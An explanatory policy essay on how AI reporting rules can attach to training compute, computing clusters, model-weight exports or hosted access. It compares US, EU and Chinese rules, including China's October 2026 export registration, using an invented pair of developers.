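# What AI Reporting Rules Should Cover: Model Weights, Training Compute or Hosted Access

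## What a reporting rule can attach to

An AI reporting rule requires someone, usually the company that builds an AI model or the owner of the computers that run it, to tell a public authority about the model. Governments want these reports because private firms hold most of the facts. An official can try a product that is on sale, but cannot tell from it how much computation was used to train the model, or whether the firm's engineers have been using a stronger one for months.

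The official ultimately wants to know about capability, meaning what a system can do when someone tests or uses it. Capability can't be measured directly, so a rule has to name something that a company can declare, such as a shipment, a long computation, a building full of chips, a class of customers, a test result or an accident. The set of objects or events that a rule names is its disclosure scope. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, write that an incident-reporting system has to specify the events, the information to give about each, who must or may report, and who receives the reports. Any reporting rule has to settle the same matters, and a mistake about scope is hard to repair elsewhere in the rule, because even a detailed form doesn't help if the system that matters never triggers it.

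Lawmakers have so far mostly based their rules on training compute. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compared the EU's AI Act, a since-revoked US executive order and the UK's emerging code of practice. All of their thresholds are based on the computation used to train a model, not the computation later used to run it.

### From the chips to the user

Developers train a model on a computing cluster, a group of AI chips networked closely enough to work on one job. A cluster's speed is measured in FLOP per second, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The owner knows the cluster's speed and address before anyone trains anything on it, so a rule can require owners to report the chips themselves.

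During a training run, the cluster's chips feed the model trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), measure how badly it predicts them, and adjust its internal numbers to make the next prediction a little better. Training compute is the total number of operations that go into producing the model. It is easy to confuse with the cluster's speed because the total is measured in FLOP and the speed in FLOP per second. A small cluster that runs for most of a year can reach the same total as a large one that runs for a few weeks.

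The training run produces a file of model weights, the numbers that the model learned. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. *Understanding New Export Controls on Advanced Computer Components and AI Model Weights* (Today's General Counsel, 2025) quotes lawyers at the firm Sidley as saying that models "produce meaningless outputs without these weights". A model is closed-weight if the developer keeps the file private and open-weight if anyone can download it. A reporting rule that attaches to the weights covers who possesses them and how they guard them.

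As soon as the training run ends, the developer can use the model internally for its own coding and research. This involves no sale and no transfer of files outside the company, so a rule triggered only by one of those events requires no report about this period, however long it lasts.

Next, the developer may offer hosted access, where the model stays on the provider's servers and customers send it text and get text back through an app or a programming interface (API). A customer abroad can use the model heavily without the weights crossing a border. They cross one only when someone moves them, for example when the developer copies them to a foreign data centre, sells them to a foreign firm, or posts them on the internet.

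Developers stop at different points along this path. In examples given by Bommasani and colleagues, Google kept its Gopher model closed, OpenAI sold access to GPT-4 through an API, Meta released the weights of Llama 3.3, and the non-profit EleutherAI made its Pythia models fully open.

### Counting a training run

For a language model, the usual estimate of training compute is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

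where *C* is training compute in FLOP, *N* is the number of active parameters (parameters being the individual numbers in the weights file) and *D* is the number of training tokens. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, explain where the 6 comes from. Passing one token forward through the model takes roughly two operations per active parameter. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about twice as many again. Two plus four makes six, for every parameter and every token.

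Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token. For these models, *N* counts only the active parameters, which can be far fewer than the total in the file. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the emissions from training models shared on Hugging Face, also uses the active count instead of the total.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which takes about 6 × 3.8×10⁹ × 3.3×10¹² ≈ 7.5×10²² FLOP. The formula omits some computation that grows with text length, but this rarely matters much in practice. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues get 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP from the formula and 4.06×10²⁵ from a detailed count, a difference of about 6%.

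One can also calculate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the peak speed of each, the length of the run in seconds and the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. An Nvidia H100, the standard training chip of 2023 and 2024, peaks near 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format, and Erben and colleagues put typical utilisation for language models between 20% and 60%. This method is attractive to a regulator because it requires no knowledge of the model's design. However, its results depend on the number format, since the same chip runs about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic.

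Neither method determines which operations to include in the total. The Commission generally counts any that contributed to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning, and excludes safety tests and failed experiments. It accepts estimates within 30%.

### Developer D and company E

An invented example makes the differences between scopes easier to follow. Neither company exists. (The letter D here is a name and has nothing to do with the token count in the formula.)

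Developer D trains a model with 2×10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 H100-class chips in its home country. Training a model with one trillion active parameters on 33 trillion tokens would take about that much compute. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per chip and 40% utilisation, the cluster delivers 4×10¹⁹ useful FLOP per second, so the run takes 5 million seconds, or about 58 days. D uses the model internally for five months, then sells API access to a filtered version that refuses certain requests. It also puts a copy of the weights on its own cloud in another country.

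Company E rents 700 chips of the same class in a third country for about 207 days. At the same utilisation, this yields 5×10²⁴ FLOP, one fortieth of D's total. With 2,500 chips, E would have finished in 58 days using the same training compute. E trains partly on answers collected from D's API, which is called distillation, and then publishes the weights for anyone to download. If E starts the day D's service opens, its model comes out about fourteen months after D began training.

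The example's scale is realistic. Erben and colleagues date the first cluster of 100,000 H100s, which Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, to July 2024. They also note that the Chinese firm DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips, about three times as many as E rents.

E's distillation also shows how much a reported total depends on the definition of training compute. Under the Commission's guidelines, E need not count the 2×10²⁶ FLOP used to train D's model. It would count the compute used to generate the answers, if they are not publicly accessible. If E collects 50 billion tokens from a model with a trillion active parameters, then at two operations per parameter per token, generating them takes 10²³ FLOP, or 2% of E's own run. E would have to guess even this figure, because D doesn't publish its parameter count and the computation happened on D's chips. E can therefore report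 its total truthfully even though D's model adds almost nothing to it.

### Two things called "access"

E buys hosted model access from D and hosted compute from the owner of a data centre. Hosted compute is the rented use of chips on which the customer runs its own training or its own models. People debating policy often call both "access" or "cloud access", which obscures a large difference in what each seller knows.

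D knows which model E is using and can keep a record of every question and answer, but it doesn't know what E does with the answers. The data-centre owner knows how many chips E has rented and for how long, but may know nothing about the software running on them. The authority would learn of an account with heavy traffic if a rule required reports only from D, or of a 207-day rental if it required them only from the data-centre owner. Someone would have to combine the two reports to work out that E was training a model on D's outputs, and the two sellers may well report to different governments.

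Checking customers also differs in practice. Ansari points out that checks on renters of training capacity usually concern large, identifiable customers who commit to long jobs, whereas a model provider receives huge numbers of small requests, many of them generated by other programs. Any data centre has few tenants like E, but there may be millions of API accounts, and E could open several.

Some drafters have treated model weights and rented computing separately. The *AI Diffusion Rule*, issued in January 2025 by the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control arm, created a control on model weights. It also listed a separate warning sign for cloud companies that rent out computing to help certain foreign-headquartered firms train a model that the control would cover. This warning sign can apply even if the weights have not left any country or do not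 exist yet.

### Reporting, publication and licensing

Reporting requires a company to inform an authority. It differs from publication, which makes the facts available to everyone, and from licensing, which requires the company to get permission before it acts.

A rule that BIS proposed in the Federal Register (2024) would only have required reporting. It would have attached to several points on the path at once: training activity, possession of weights, safety test results, and large clusters. Companies would have filed every quarter on what they had done and what they planned for the next six months, and the government would have kept the filings confidential. The six-month plans matter most for a company like D, because a 58-day run can begin and end between two quarterly filings. Without them, officials might not learn about the model until it already existed.

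Bommasani and colleagues argue that companies can give commercially sensitive facts to a government at little risk if it protects them well. They also argue that public disclosure is much more likely to produce accountability, because journalists and researchers can then work on the material alongside officials. Whether confidential or public reporting is better depends on the fact in question. For example, a description of how D guards its weights would help a thief more than a regulator, which favors reporting it confidentially.

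Many of the rules people cite in arguments about scope are licensing rules. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes the January 2025 rule as a worldwide licence requirement for exports of advanced chips and of closed weights trained on more than 10²⁶ operations. Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* adds that the rule did not control weights freely available to the public. A licensing rule is still evidence of what a reporting rule could cover, since a drafter could replace "obtain a licence" with "file a notice" without changing the scope. With that change, the January 2025 rule would require a notice about D's copy abroad in the example, unless an exception covered it. It would not require one about E's model, which is below the threshold and open-weight.

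The number of licence applications probably somewhat understates what a reporting rule with the same wording would record. A firm that may be refused a licence has a reason to rearrange its business, perhaps by keeping the model weights in its home country and selling API access instead, while a firm that only has to fill in a form has much less reason to do so.

### What it means to track capability

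Erben and colleagues list "capability-tracking" as the first advantage of using training compute as a regulatory measure. To track capability, any disclosure scope should record the capable systems, leave out the weak ones, do so early enough to matter, and keep doing so as methods change.

Failing to record a capable system is the most serious kind of failure and the hardest to notice. If an authority receives no report about E, it cannot tell whether E has no model worth reporting or has one that the rule doesn't cover.

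Leaving out weak systems helps regulators as well as businesses, because regulators have only so many people to read reports. The Commission's guidelines show why a compute threshold alone is not enough to identify those systems. Their indicative threshold for a general-purpose model is 10²³ FLOP, but they describe models for playing chess, forecasting weather and sharpening images that each took ten times as much. The guidelines exclude all of these because none generates language, or images or video from text, or because each does only a narrow task. They also allow for a model below the threshold that turns out to be broadly competent. In effect, the Commission supplements the number with a judgement about capability, which is sensible but requires somebody to make that judgement.

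These two tests conflict whenever a rule's scope depends on a threshold. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP covers D's model but not E's. Lowering it to 10²⁴ brings in E's model, along with every other model trained with that much compute, good or bad.

How early a report needs to arrive depends on what the authority plans to do with it. Bommasani and colleagues observe that a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, while test results exist only after development, and figures on a model's impact only after people are using it. According to Erben and colleagues, a developer planning its infrastructure three to twelve months ahead has only a very uncertain estimate of total compute. It gets a confident figure between a few days and two weeks before the run, once it has committed the chips. For D, a report at that point would reach officials about seven months before the first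 sale. If the rule attached to the sale instead, D's own staff would already have been using the unfiltered model for five months when the report arrived.

The fourth test is durability. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation, and Erben and colleagues expect some of them to move towards continuous training, in which a "run" has no clear start or end. Either change can make a scope unsuitable even if it worked well when drafted. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that lawmakers need a way to replace the metric as well as adjust the threshold, which goes well beyond what most threshold clauses provide for.

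The four tests do not cover whether an outsider can confirm what a company declares. An outsider can easily check the address of a data centre, but it reveals little about any model inside. A developer's private test results may reveal a great deal and still be very hard to check.

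## The case for reporting exports of model weights

A reporting rule can apply when a weights file leaves the country. Export is one small step between the chips and the user, but there are good reasons to choose it, and in October 2026 China built a registration system around it.

### What leaves with the file

A weights file contains the result of a training run, and copying it costs almost nothing. Developer D in the invented example trained its model for 58 days on 100,000 chips. At two bytes per number, the trillion active parameters take up two terabytes, which D could send abroad over a 10-gigabit line in less than half an hour. Using the model also takes far less compute than training it, since generating a trillion tokens takes 2×10²⁴ FLOP, or 1% of what D used for training. A foreign firm that could never afford D's training run may therefore be able to afford to run the model,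 and an authority that counts only training runs and large clusters would have no reason to suspect that the firm has it.

The sender also can't take the file back. If D catches an API customer doing something dangerous, it can close the account the same day. A customer that has the weights can copy them, train the refusals out of them and run them on machines with no internet connection. D's contract may oblige the customer to delete the file, but D can't find out how many copies exist. A report about weights is therefore far more useful before the transfer than after it, while a late report about API sales can still be useful.

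Weights are probably a more durable basis for a rule than training runs. Developers that move to continuous training would still save the weights at intervals, as checkpoints, and each checkpoint either leaves the country or stays. (Any threshold that decides which checkpoints count can still go out of date.)

Governments also have long experience recording technology exports. MOFCOM's *商务部新闻发言人就调整《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》应询答记者问* (2025), a set of press answers from China's Ministry of Commerce, describes three classes of technology. Nobody may export prohibited technology, exporters need a licence for restricted technology, and they may freely export everything else as long as they register the contract. Chinese officials can start from these licences and registrations to find out which models Chinese firms license to foreigners. Training runs and internal use don't produce such records because neither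 involves a foreign buyer.

However, two terabytes of weights can cross a border without passing through customs. An export rule for weights depends on exporters declaring what they send, and it produces no record when someone steals a copy.

### Announcement No. 48

On 16 October 2026, MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48 (*商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). It contains draft new entries for China's Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, on which the public could comment until 15 November. It also contains an order to register any export of the listed technologies beforehand, which took effect on the day of issue.

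The draft lists 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by a Beijing law firm, counts six of the AI entries as prohibitions and 17 as restrictions. According to the newsletter ChinaTalk (2026), the restricted entry for large models covers weights, key checkpoints, source code, architecture design, and methods for speeding up training and use. A company could therefore need a licence to send a foreign partner its training code, even if the weights stayed in China.

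Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists other AI entries that prohibit exporting models that developers trained on China's "core data" and provide as a service, and require a licence to export those trained on its "important data". Jincheng Tongda & Neal point out that these entries can apply to a weights file even if the data never leaves China.

None of this binds anyone while the catalogue remains a draft, and the ministries do not appear to have finalised it by early December. Akin wrote on 20 November that the scope of the controls was still "unsettled". Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), dated 1 December, says the ministries had yet to decide the final scope, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, still treats the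 entries as a proposal. Law firms sometimes republish older alerts, so these may have been written before the dates they carry, but nothing suggests that the catalogue had been finalised.

The registration order has applied since 16 October and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. It covers exports that companies had begun but not completed. In the ministry's questions and answers, which ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reprints, a spokesperson said the order's purposes were to learn about demand for these exports, manage them better and guard against risk. National Law Review (2026) describes the registration as a filing, not an approval. China therefore has a reporting rule for exports of AI technology for now, with a licensing rule planned to follow.

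ChinaTalk found no earlier catalogue revision that came with interim registration, and concludes that Beijing is collecting data before it decides what to license. That seems plausible and fits the purposes the ministry gave. Collecting data first would also be sensible for other governments, because a few months of filings would show how many exports a given wording covers before exporters have to wait for permission.

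### The four triggers and the form

An exporter of a listed technology has to register in any of four situations:

1. It transfers ownership of the technology abroad, for example by selling the intellectual property.
2. It licenses technology in China for use abroad. Jincheng Tongda & Neal give the licensing of model weights as an example.
3. The owner or actual controller of technology in China changes to a foreign entity.
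4. MOFCOM explicitly requires registration in some other situation.

The third trigger applies even if no file moves. ChinaTalk connects it to Manus, a Chinese start-up that built AI agents and had moved to Singapore. Meta signed a deal to buy Manus in December 2025, and the Chinese authorities had it reversed after a security review. A foreign buyer of such a company gets control of the technology along with the shares, so a rule limited to shipments of files would miss this transfer of control. The third trigger also has a gap, because a minority investment that changes neither ownership nor control would not by itself require registration, according to National Law Review.

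Exporters file through MOFCOM's online system for technology trade. They give basic details of themselves and the recipient, the destination, the technology and its intended use, and the expected value of the export. According to ChinaTalk, the form also requires a technology code, a secrecy grade, and an explanation for any export without a contract. The explanation field may be meant to cover open releases and code that a company shares within its group.

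All of this information is about a transaction. Neither MOFCOM's summary of the form nor ChinaTalk's mentions test results, training compute or parameter counts. An official who reads a filing can tell that a company in Hangzhou is licensing a restricted model to a firm in Dubai for customer service, but would have to look elsewhere to learn how good the model is. Almost the only evidence of capability in such a filing is that the exporter thought a listed entry applied.

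### Three ways to qualify

The draft restricts a model's core technology if the model meets any one of three tests: at least 10²⁶ FLOP of computation, at least two trillion parameters, or a global top 10 ranking at the time of export.

The compute test had little practical effect when the draft came out. Using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, ChinaTalk reported no released Chinese model above 10²⁶ FLOP as of 20 October. The parameter test had more effect, because ChinaTalk names four Chinese models since mid-2024 with more than two trillion parameters: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B.

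The last of these shows why the two tests give such different results. Its name indicates 2.4 trillion total parameters, with 95 billion active for each token. By the usual formula, training it takes 6 × 95×10⁹ = 5.7×10¹¹ FLOP per token, so it would need about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Developer D used 33 trillion. A mixture-of-experts model like this can be very large and still fall far short of the compute threshold, which is why ChinaTalk considers total parameters the better measure for Chinese developers.

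However, a developer chooses how many parameters a model has, and can stop at 1.9 trillion to avoid the rule. The threshold may also come to include many ordinary models. Alibaba said in September that it planned models of five to ten trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The ministry has promised to remove outdated technology from the catalogue, but somebody would have to keep doing it.

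Of the three tests, only the top-10 test refers to what a model can do, and it mixes capability with other measures. A note to the draft, quoted by ChinaTalk, refers to public evaluations by "mainstream" testing organisations and large industrial platforms. These may cover overall performance, specialised abilities, call volume (how often people use the model), safety or training efficiency, and the list is open-ended. A cheap and popular model of middling ability could qualify on call volume alone.

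### One model, several kinds of delivery

The ministry's answers also explain how the final catalogue would treat a restricted model, depending on how it reaches foreign users. According to the Xinhua report *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026), the spokesperson said the decisive point is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside it. The table sets out the results. Its last column is an inference from the wording of the four triggers, because the ministry's answers on delivery concern the later licensing rules, not the interim registration.

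| How the model reaches users abroad | Draft treatment once the catalogue takes effect | Interim registration since 16 October |
|---|---|---|
| API, app, website or software service | Outside the control | No trigger clearly applies |
| Lightweight version on the user's own device | Outside the control | Unclear |
| Copy on the developer's own cloud abroad | An export, with automatic licensing where risk is relatively controllable | Unclear, since owner and operator may stay the same |
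| Copy on a foreign customer's machines | An export that needs a licence | Required if the customer receives a licence to use the weights |
| First open release | An export, with automatic licensing | Unclear, since it has no named recipient |
| Weights that are already public | Excluded | Excluded |

Jincheng Tongda & Neal explain the treatment of APIs by what the customer receives. An API customer can use the model but doesn't get the weights and can't run it independently, whereas a customer who installs the weights can, even if the Chinese company keeps all the intellectual property.

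A company can also export a model by copying the weights to its own cloud servers abroad, though this case is less intuitive. Suppose a Chinese company serves a customer in Jakarta from a data centre in Shanghai, then copies the weights to its own servers in Singapore to make the service faster. The company has now exported the model, even though the customer still uses the same API and may not notice any difference. National Law Review accordingly warns that calling something an API service does not settle whether a model has been exported. An authority would get a report when the weights were copied, although the customer's access to the model had not changed. The report would still have some value, because the copy in Singapore could be stolen or seized there.

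Automatic licensing may work much like reporting in practice. The ministry's phrase for it, "即报即出", means roughly that the export can go ahead as soon as the company reports it. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* likewise describes these exports as proceeding upon registration. If the final procedure is that light, the authority would get a record of each new copy on a Chinese company's foreign cloud and of each first open release above the thresholds, with little work for the company. National Law Review notes that the ministries have not yet defined the procedure or who qualifies for it.

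They have also left "lightweight" undefined, which could be a large gap. Developers often compress a model by storing each number with fewer bits, or distil a big model into a smaller one. If a compressed version that performs nearly as well counted as lightweight, a company could put a capable model on foreign machines without reporting it.

### The American control on closed weights

The United States had already written an export rule for weights. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 included a control on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, listed under Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) explains that BIS would have reviewed applications with a presumption of denial, so applicants should have expected a refusal. An exception covered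 end users in 18 partner countries and territories, including Japan and the United Kingdom, with limits on where the recipient could have its headquarters.

The rule exempted published weights, and also closed weights less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model. The second exemption tied the control to what people could already download, so each stronger open release would have freed more closed models from the licence requirement without the regulator having to amend the threshold. The regulator would still have had to decide which open model was the most powerful, which raises much the same difficulty as China's top-10 test.

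Companies had until 15 May 2025 to start complying with the licence requirements, but on 13 May BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* (2025) noted that BIS had not specifically addressed what would happen to the control on weights. The formal rescission came eighteen months later, which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes as part of a rule mainly about foreign companies' remote use of American chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that this rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) did not mention weights in its press statement, but rescinding the Diffusion Rule presumably removed the control on weights, 4E091, because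 that rule had created it.

Drafters of a reporting rule can learn from the wording of the American control. But nobody ever had to apply for a licence under it, so it provides no evidence of how many exports such a rule would record or how many companies would avoid it by selling API access instead.

Chinese officials could have read the American rule before they wrote their own. CCID's *人工智能扩散框架* (2025), a Chinese think tank's translation of the Diffusion Rule, came out on 19 May, six days after BIS abandoned enforcement. Its translators hoped it would help government departments. This doesn't prove that anyone copied the American threshold, though ChinaTalk notes that the Chinese one is identical and that MOFCOM spoke of following international practice.

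The two rules differ most over open release. The American rule stopped applying once a developer published its weights. The Chinese draft excludes weights that are already public but treats the first release as an export, so the developer would have to go through automatic licensing before publishing. China has been stricter with rare-earth technology. The controls MOFCOM (2025) announced also excluded whatever was already public, but they set penalties for anyone who published controlled technology without permission.

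### What an export rule leaves out

The most serious objection is that an export rule produces no record while a model's weights stay in the country, even if the developer sells API access to customers worldwide. Defenders of the rule can answer that it is meant to track who else obtains the model. A government can summon the developer's managers or inspect its offices if it wants to know more, but it has no such power over a foreign company that already has the weights.

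That is a fair answer for a government that mainly worries about the spread of model weights. It does little for a government that wants to know how capable its own developers' systems are, because officials have to suspect there is something to ask about before they can ask. Other governments learn even less, because the exporter reports only to its own government.

Arms control offers a precedent for recording transfers first. In 1991, the United Nations General Assembly set up the Register of Conventional Arms and asked member states to report their yearly imports and exports of major weapons, such as tanks, combat aircraft and warships. It only invited them to add, as background, information on the weapons they hold and those they buy from their own industry. States were evidently more willing to disclose what they traded than what they had, and a government trying to negotiate an international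 register of AI models might well find the same.

The comparison with arms exports is weaker here because reports of weight transfers are less informative. A country that sells a tank no longer has it, and the buyer cannot copy it. Adding up a country's tank imports over many years therefore gives a rough idea of its arsenal, at least if it has no tank factory. An exporter of weights keeps the original, and one reported transfer could lead to any number of copies. Buyers and sellers are also both asked to report to the Register, so an outsider can compare their figures, whereas only the exporter is asked to report under Announcement No. 48.

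Officials can download a public model and test it, which gives them much better information than any form would. This answers a second complaint, that a rule excluding public weights misses many of the strongest Chinese models. Reports on each later download would be worthless and impossible to collect. The exclusion does give companies an incentive to publish very large models before the catalogue becomes final, as ChinaTalk points out.

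Privately modified versions of public models are also an awkward case. Suppose a company takes a public model with 2.4 trillion parameters, trains it further in private and delivers the result to a foreign customer. The new weights have never been public, and there are still 2.4 trillion of them. On a literal reading, the company would need a licence even if its extra training changed very little, because the parameter test does not measure whether the changes matter.

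Whether a model meets the top-10 test can depend on the ranking used. The draft names no ranking body, and as ChinaTalk observes, different bodies often disagree because they use different tests and formulas. A model could also be tenth when the parties sign a contract and twelfth when the developer exports the weights. But because the test is relative, nobody has to revise it when models improve, and a developer can't avoid it by trimming the parameter count. Vagueness also does less harm in a reporting rule than in a licensing rule, because a company in doubt can simply file a report. MOFCOM could remove much of the doubt by naming a few rankings and a date on which to consult them.

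The test would be harder to repair for models that nobody outside the company has tried. It works worst for these models, and the authority has no other source of information about them. Public evaluations mostly cover models that people can use. If a developer licenses the weights of an unreleased model to a foreign partner, the model has no public score and no call volume, so only the compute and parameter tests remain.

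### What the authority would learn about D and E

Suppose the home countries of D and E both adopted the Chinese draft. D's training run, its five months of internal use and its API sales would all go unreported. D would have to report the copy of the weights on its own cloud abroad, because the model's training compute, 2×10²⁶ FLOP, is above the threshold. If D made that copy when it launched the API, the report would arrive about seven months after training began. It would give the destination and the date, and imply that D had a model large or good enough to qualify. The interim registration alone might not require even this report, because D has not sold the model to anyone, and has not licensed it either unless a separate subsidiary runs the foreign cloud.

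E would probably not appear in the records. It collected its training data through D's API, which the control does not cover. It trained on rented chips in a third country, so the weights were created abroad and may never have crossed E's border. If E did bring them home and publish them from there, 5×10²⁴ FLOP would be below the threshold for the compute test, and the parameter test would apply only if E had chosen an unusually large design. The top-10 test would not apply either, because E's model has no public ranking before its release, and by the time it could earn one, anyone can download the weights and the public-domain exclusion applies.

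## The case for reporting domestic training and computing clusters

The Chinese draft would have revealed D's model only because D copied the weights abroad. A rule covering the training run, or the chips used for it, could produce a report before the model existed, even if D never exported anything.

### Reports that arrive before the model

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, accepts that basing scrutiny on specific capabilities would be more direct. But people often discover what a system can do only after training or even releasing it, and by then somebody may have stolen or misused it. Training compute is only a rough substitute for capability, but it can be estimated before training begins, which gives officials time to line up testers and ask how the company will guard the weights.

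Few companies can afford the largest training runs. Belfield, writing in 2024, expected that regulators could concentrate on the five to ten biggest firms in the world, each making one or two such runs a year. Even fewer companies supply the chips. Many steps in making an AI chip have between one and three manufacturers, he writes, whereas each of the goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of states that restricts nuclear exports, has between 6 and 59 worldwide. An authority could therefore check what data centres declare against what a handful of chip companies sold.

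The largest clusters are also difficult to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how well outsiders can find undeclared data centres. About 10,000 H100s draw 10 megawatts and need rows of cooling towers or large chillers. This equipment looks out of place beside a building of only 2,000 square metres, so satellite images usually reveal the site. But a hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with no noticeable cooling outside. D's cluster is ten times larger than the 10,000-H100 facility, though the paper doesn't rule out that an owner who worked hard at it could hide a cluster of that size.

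Under a cluster rule, the authority also learns what a country has, as well as what it ships. Chips, like the tanks in the UN arms register and unlike model weights, can't be copied, so officials can add up the chips in a country and get a meaningful total. The total is useful even when nobody is training a large model, because an owner that uses its chips to answer customers' questions this month can use many of them for training next month.

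The case for these reporting rules depends on the strongest models still needing large training runs. Belfield says his proposals would be "much less motivating" if better algorithms, or methods for training across scattered sites, made concentrated computing less important.

### The American proposal of 2024

The most detailed rule of this kind is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), the proposal for quarterly filings described earlier. It would have applied to American citizens and permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and any organisation formed under American law, including its foreign branches. It would also have treated universities and research centres as companies.

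Anyone in these groups would have had to notify BIS by email if they did either of two things, or planned to within six months:

- conduct a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, or
- acquire, develop or come into possession of a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum speed above 10²⁰ operations per second and networking faster than 300 gigabits per second.

The networking condition distinguishes a cluster that can train one large model from a building full of unrelated machines. During training, the chips constantly exchange their adjustments to the model, and slow links would leave them idle. BIS counted machines as one cluster if they were "transitively connected", so if machine A has a fast link to B and B has one to C, all three belong to the same cluster. An owner couldn't claim that A and C were in separate clusters just because they had no direct link. Mayer Brown's *US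 Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting Development* (2024) notes that President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which had required the Commerce Department to collect these reports, set the networking threshold at 100 gigabits. BIS's higher threshold would have left out clusters with link speeds between the two.

BIS defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, including fine-tuning, so a company couldn't avoid the threshold by calling the last stage of training something else. BIS planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, with a threshold of 10²³ operations.

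The filing dates were the 15th of January, April, July and October. If D planned to start training on 1 June, its January notice would have had to include the run, because that notice covered plans up to 15 July. Officials would learn of any run planned that far ahead three to six months before it started, depending on where the start date fell in the quarter. D's two months of training and five of internal use would add seven months, so officials would have heard about the model ten to thirteen months before anyone could buy access.

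However, Erben and colleagues found that estimates made that early are very uncertain. In January, D might honestly expect to use 8×10²⁵ operations, report nothing, and find by May that it needs more than twice as many.

The notice would have been short, but BIS would then have sent detailed questions. The company would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to complete any incomplete answer, and seven days to clarify an answer. The questions would have had to cover the training and its security, who owned and possessed the weights and how they protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do something dangerous or wrong. BIS could also have asked about anything else relevant to safety or national security.

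This two-step design is the best feature of the proposal. Training compute determines only which companies must answer questions, and their answers can contain evidence of capability that a compute figure lacks. The Chinese export form has no equivalent. LawAI, an institute that studies AI law, adds that BIS could have collected information indefinitely and changed its questions as AI changed, whereas each of its earlier industry surveys produced a single snapshot. A company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop reporting.

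The draft was weaker on clusters that already existed. Executive Order 14110 covered anyone who "possessed" a large cluster, but the draft's operative text referred to "coming into possession" of one. Read literally, that wording might have exempted an owner that bought all its chips before the rule took effect, unless it also trained a large model. A drafter who wants a full inventory should require owners to report what they hold on a fixed date.

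### How big a cluster is that?

An H100 peaks at about 0.99×10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit format without sparsity, a technique that doubles the advertised speed by skipping zeros. BIS excluded sparsity from its threshold. Reaching 10²⁰ operations per second therefore takes about 101,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, or about 50,500 in 8-bit.

BIS didn't say which number format to use, though a one-line definition would have settled the matter. It referred to "integer or floating-point operations" and to the theoretical maximum for AI training, which probably favours the faster format, since developers can train in 8-bit. But an owner of 70,000 H100s could have argued either way, and so could D, whose 100,000 chips are almost exactly at the threshold in 16-bit and at twice the threshold in 8-bit.

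A cluster at the threshold would take 11.6 days to perform 10²⁶ operations at its full rated speed, but real training is slower. At the 40% utilisation assumed for D, the same cluster would take 29 days, one half as large would take 58 days, and 10,000 H100s would take about nine and a half months.

BIS therefore needed both thresholds. A rule limited to clusters would miss some very large training runs, because a company can train a reportable model on a cluster much too small to report if it trains for long enough. A cloud company that owns 200,000 chips and rents them out without training anything itself would not be covered by a rule limited to training runs.

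### After the executive order

BIS sent companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, according to the Federal Register notice, so the government collected one round of answers. But BIS never collected quarterly reports. The rule that would have required them was still a proposal when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025.

In September 2025, Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) still listed the proposal among the rules at the Commerce Department's "Final Rule Stage". This is weak evidence that anyone was working on it, because agencies can leave dormant items on these lists for years, and BIS does not appear to have issued a final rule since. A later president could still use the Defense Production Act, the statute BIS relied on to demand the information. California and New York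 have used the same 10²⁶ figure in laws aimed at developers.

### The European presumption

The European Union has a compute threshold in force. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the American figure. D's cluster would pass the EU threshold on the third day of training.

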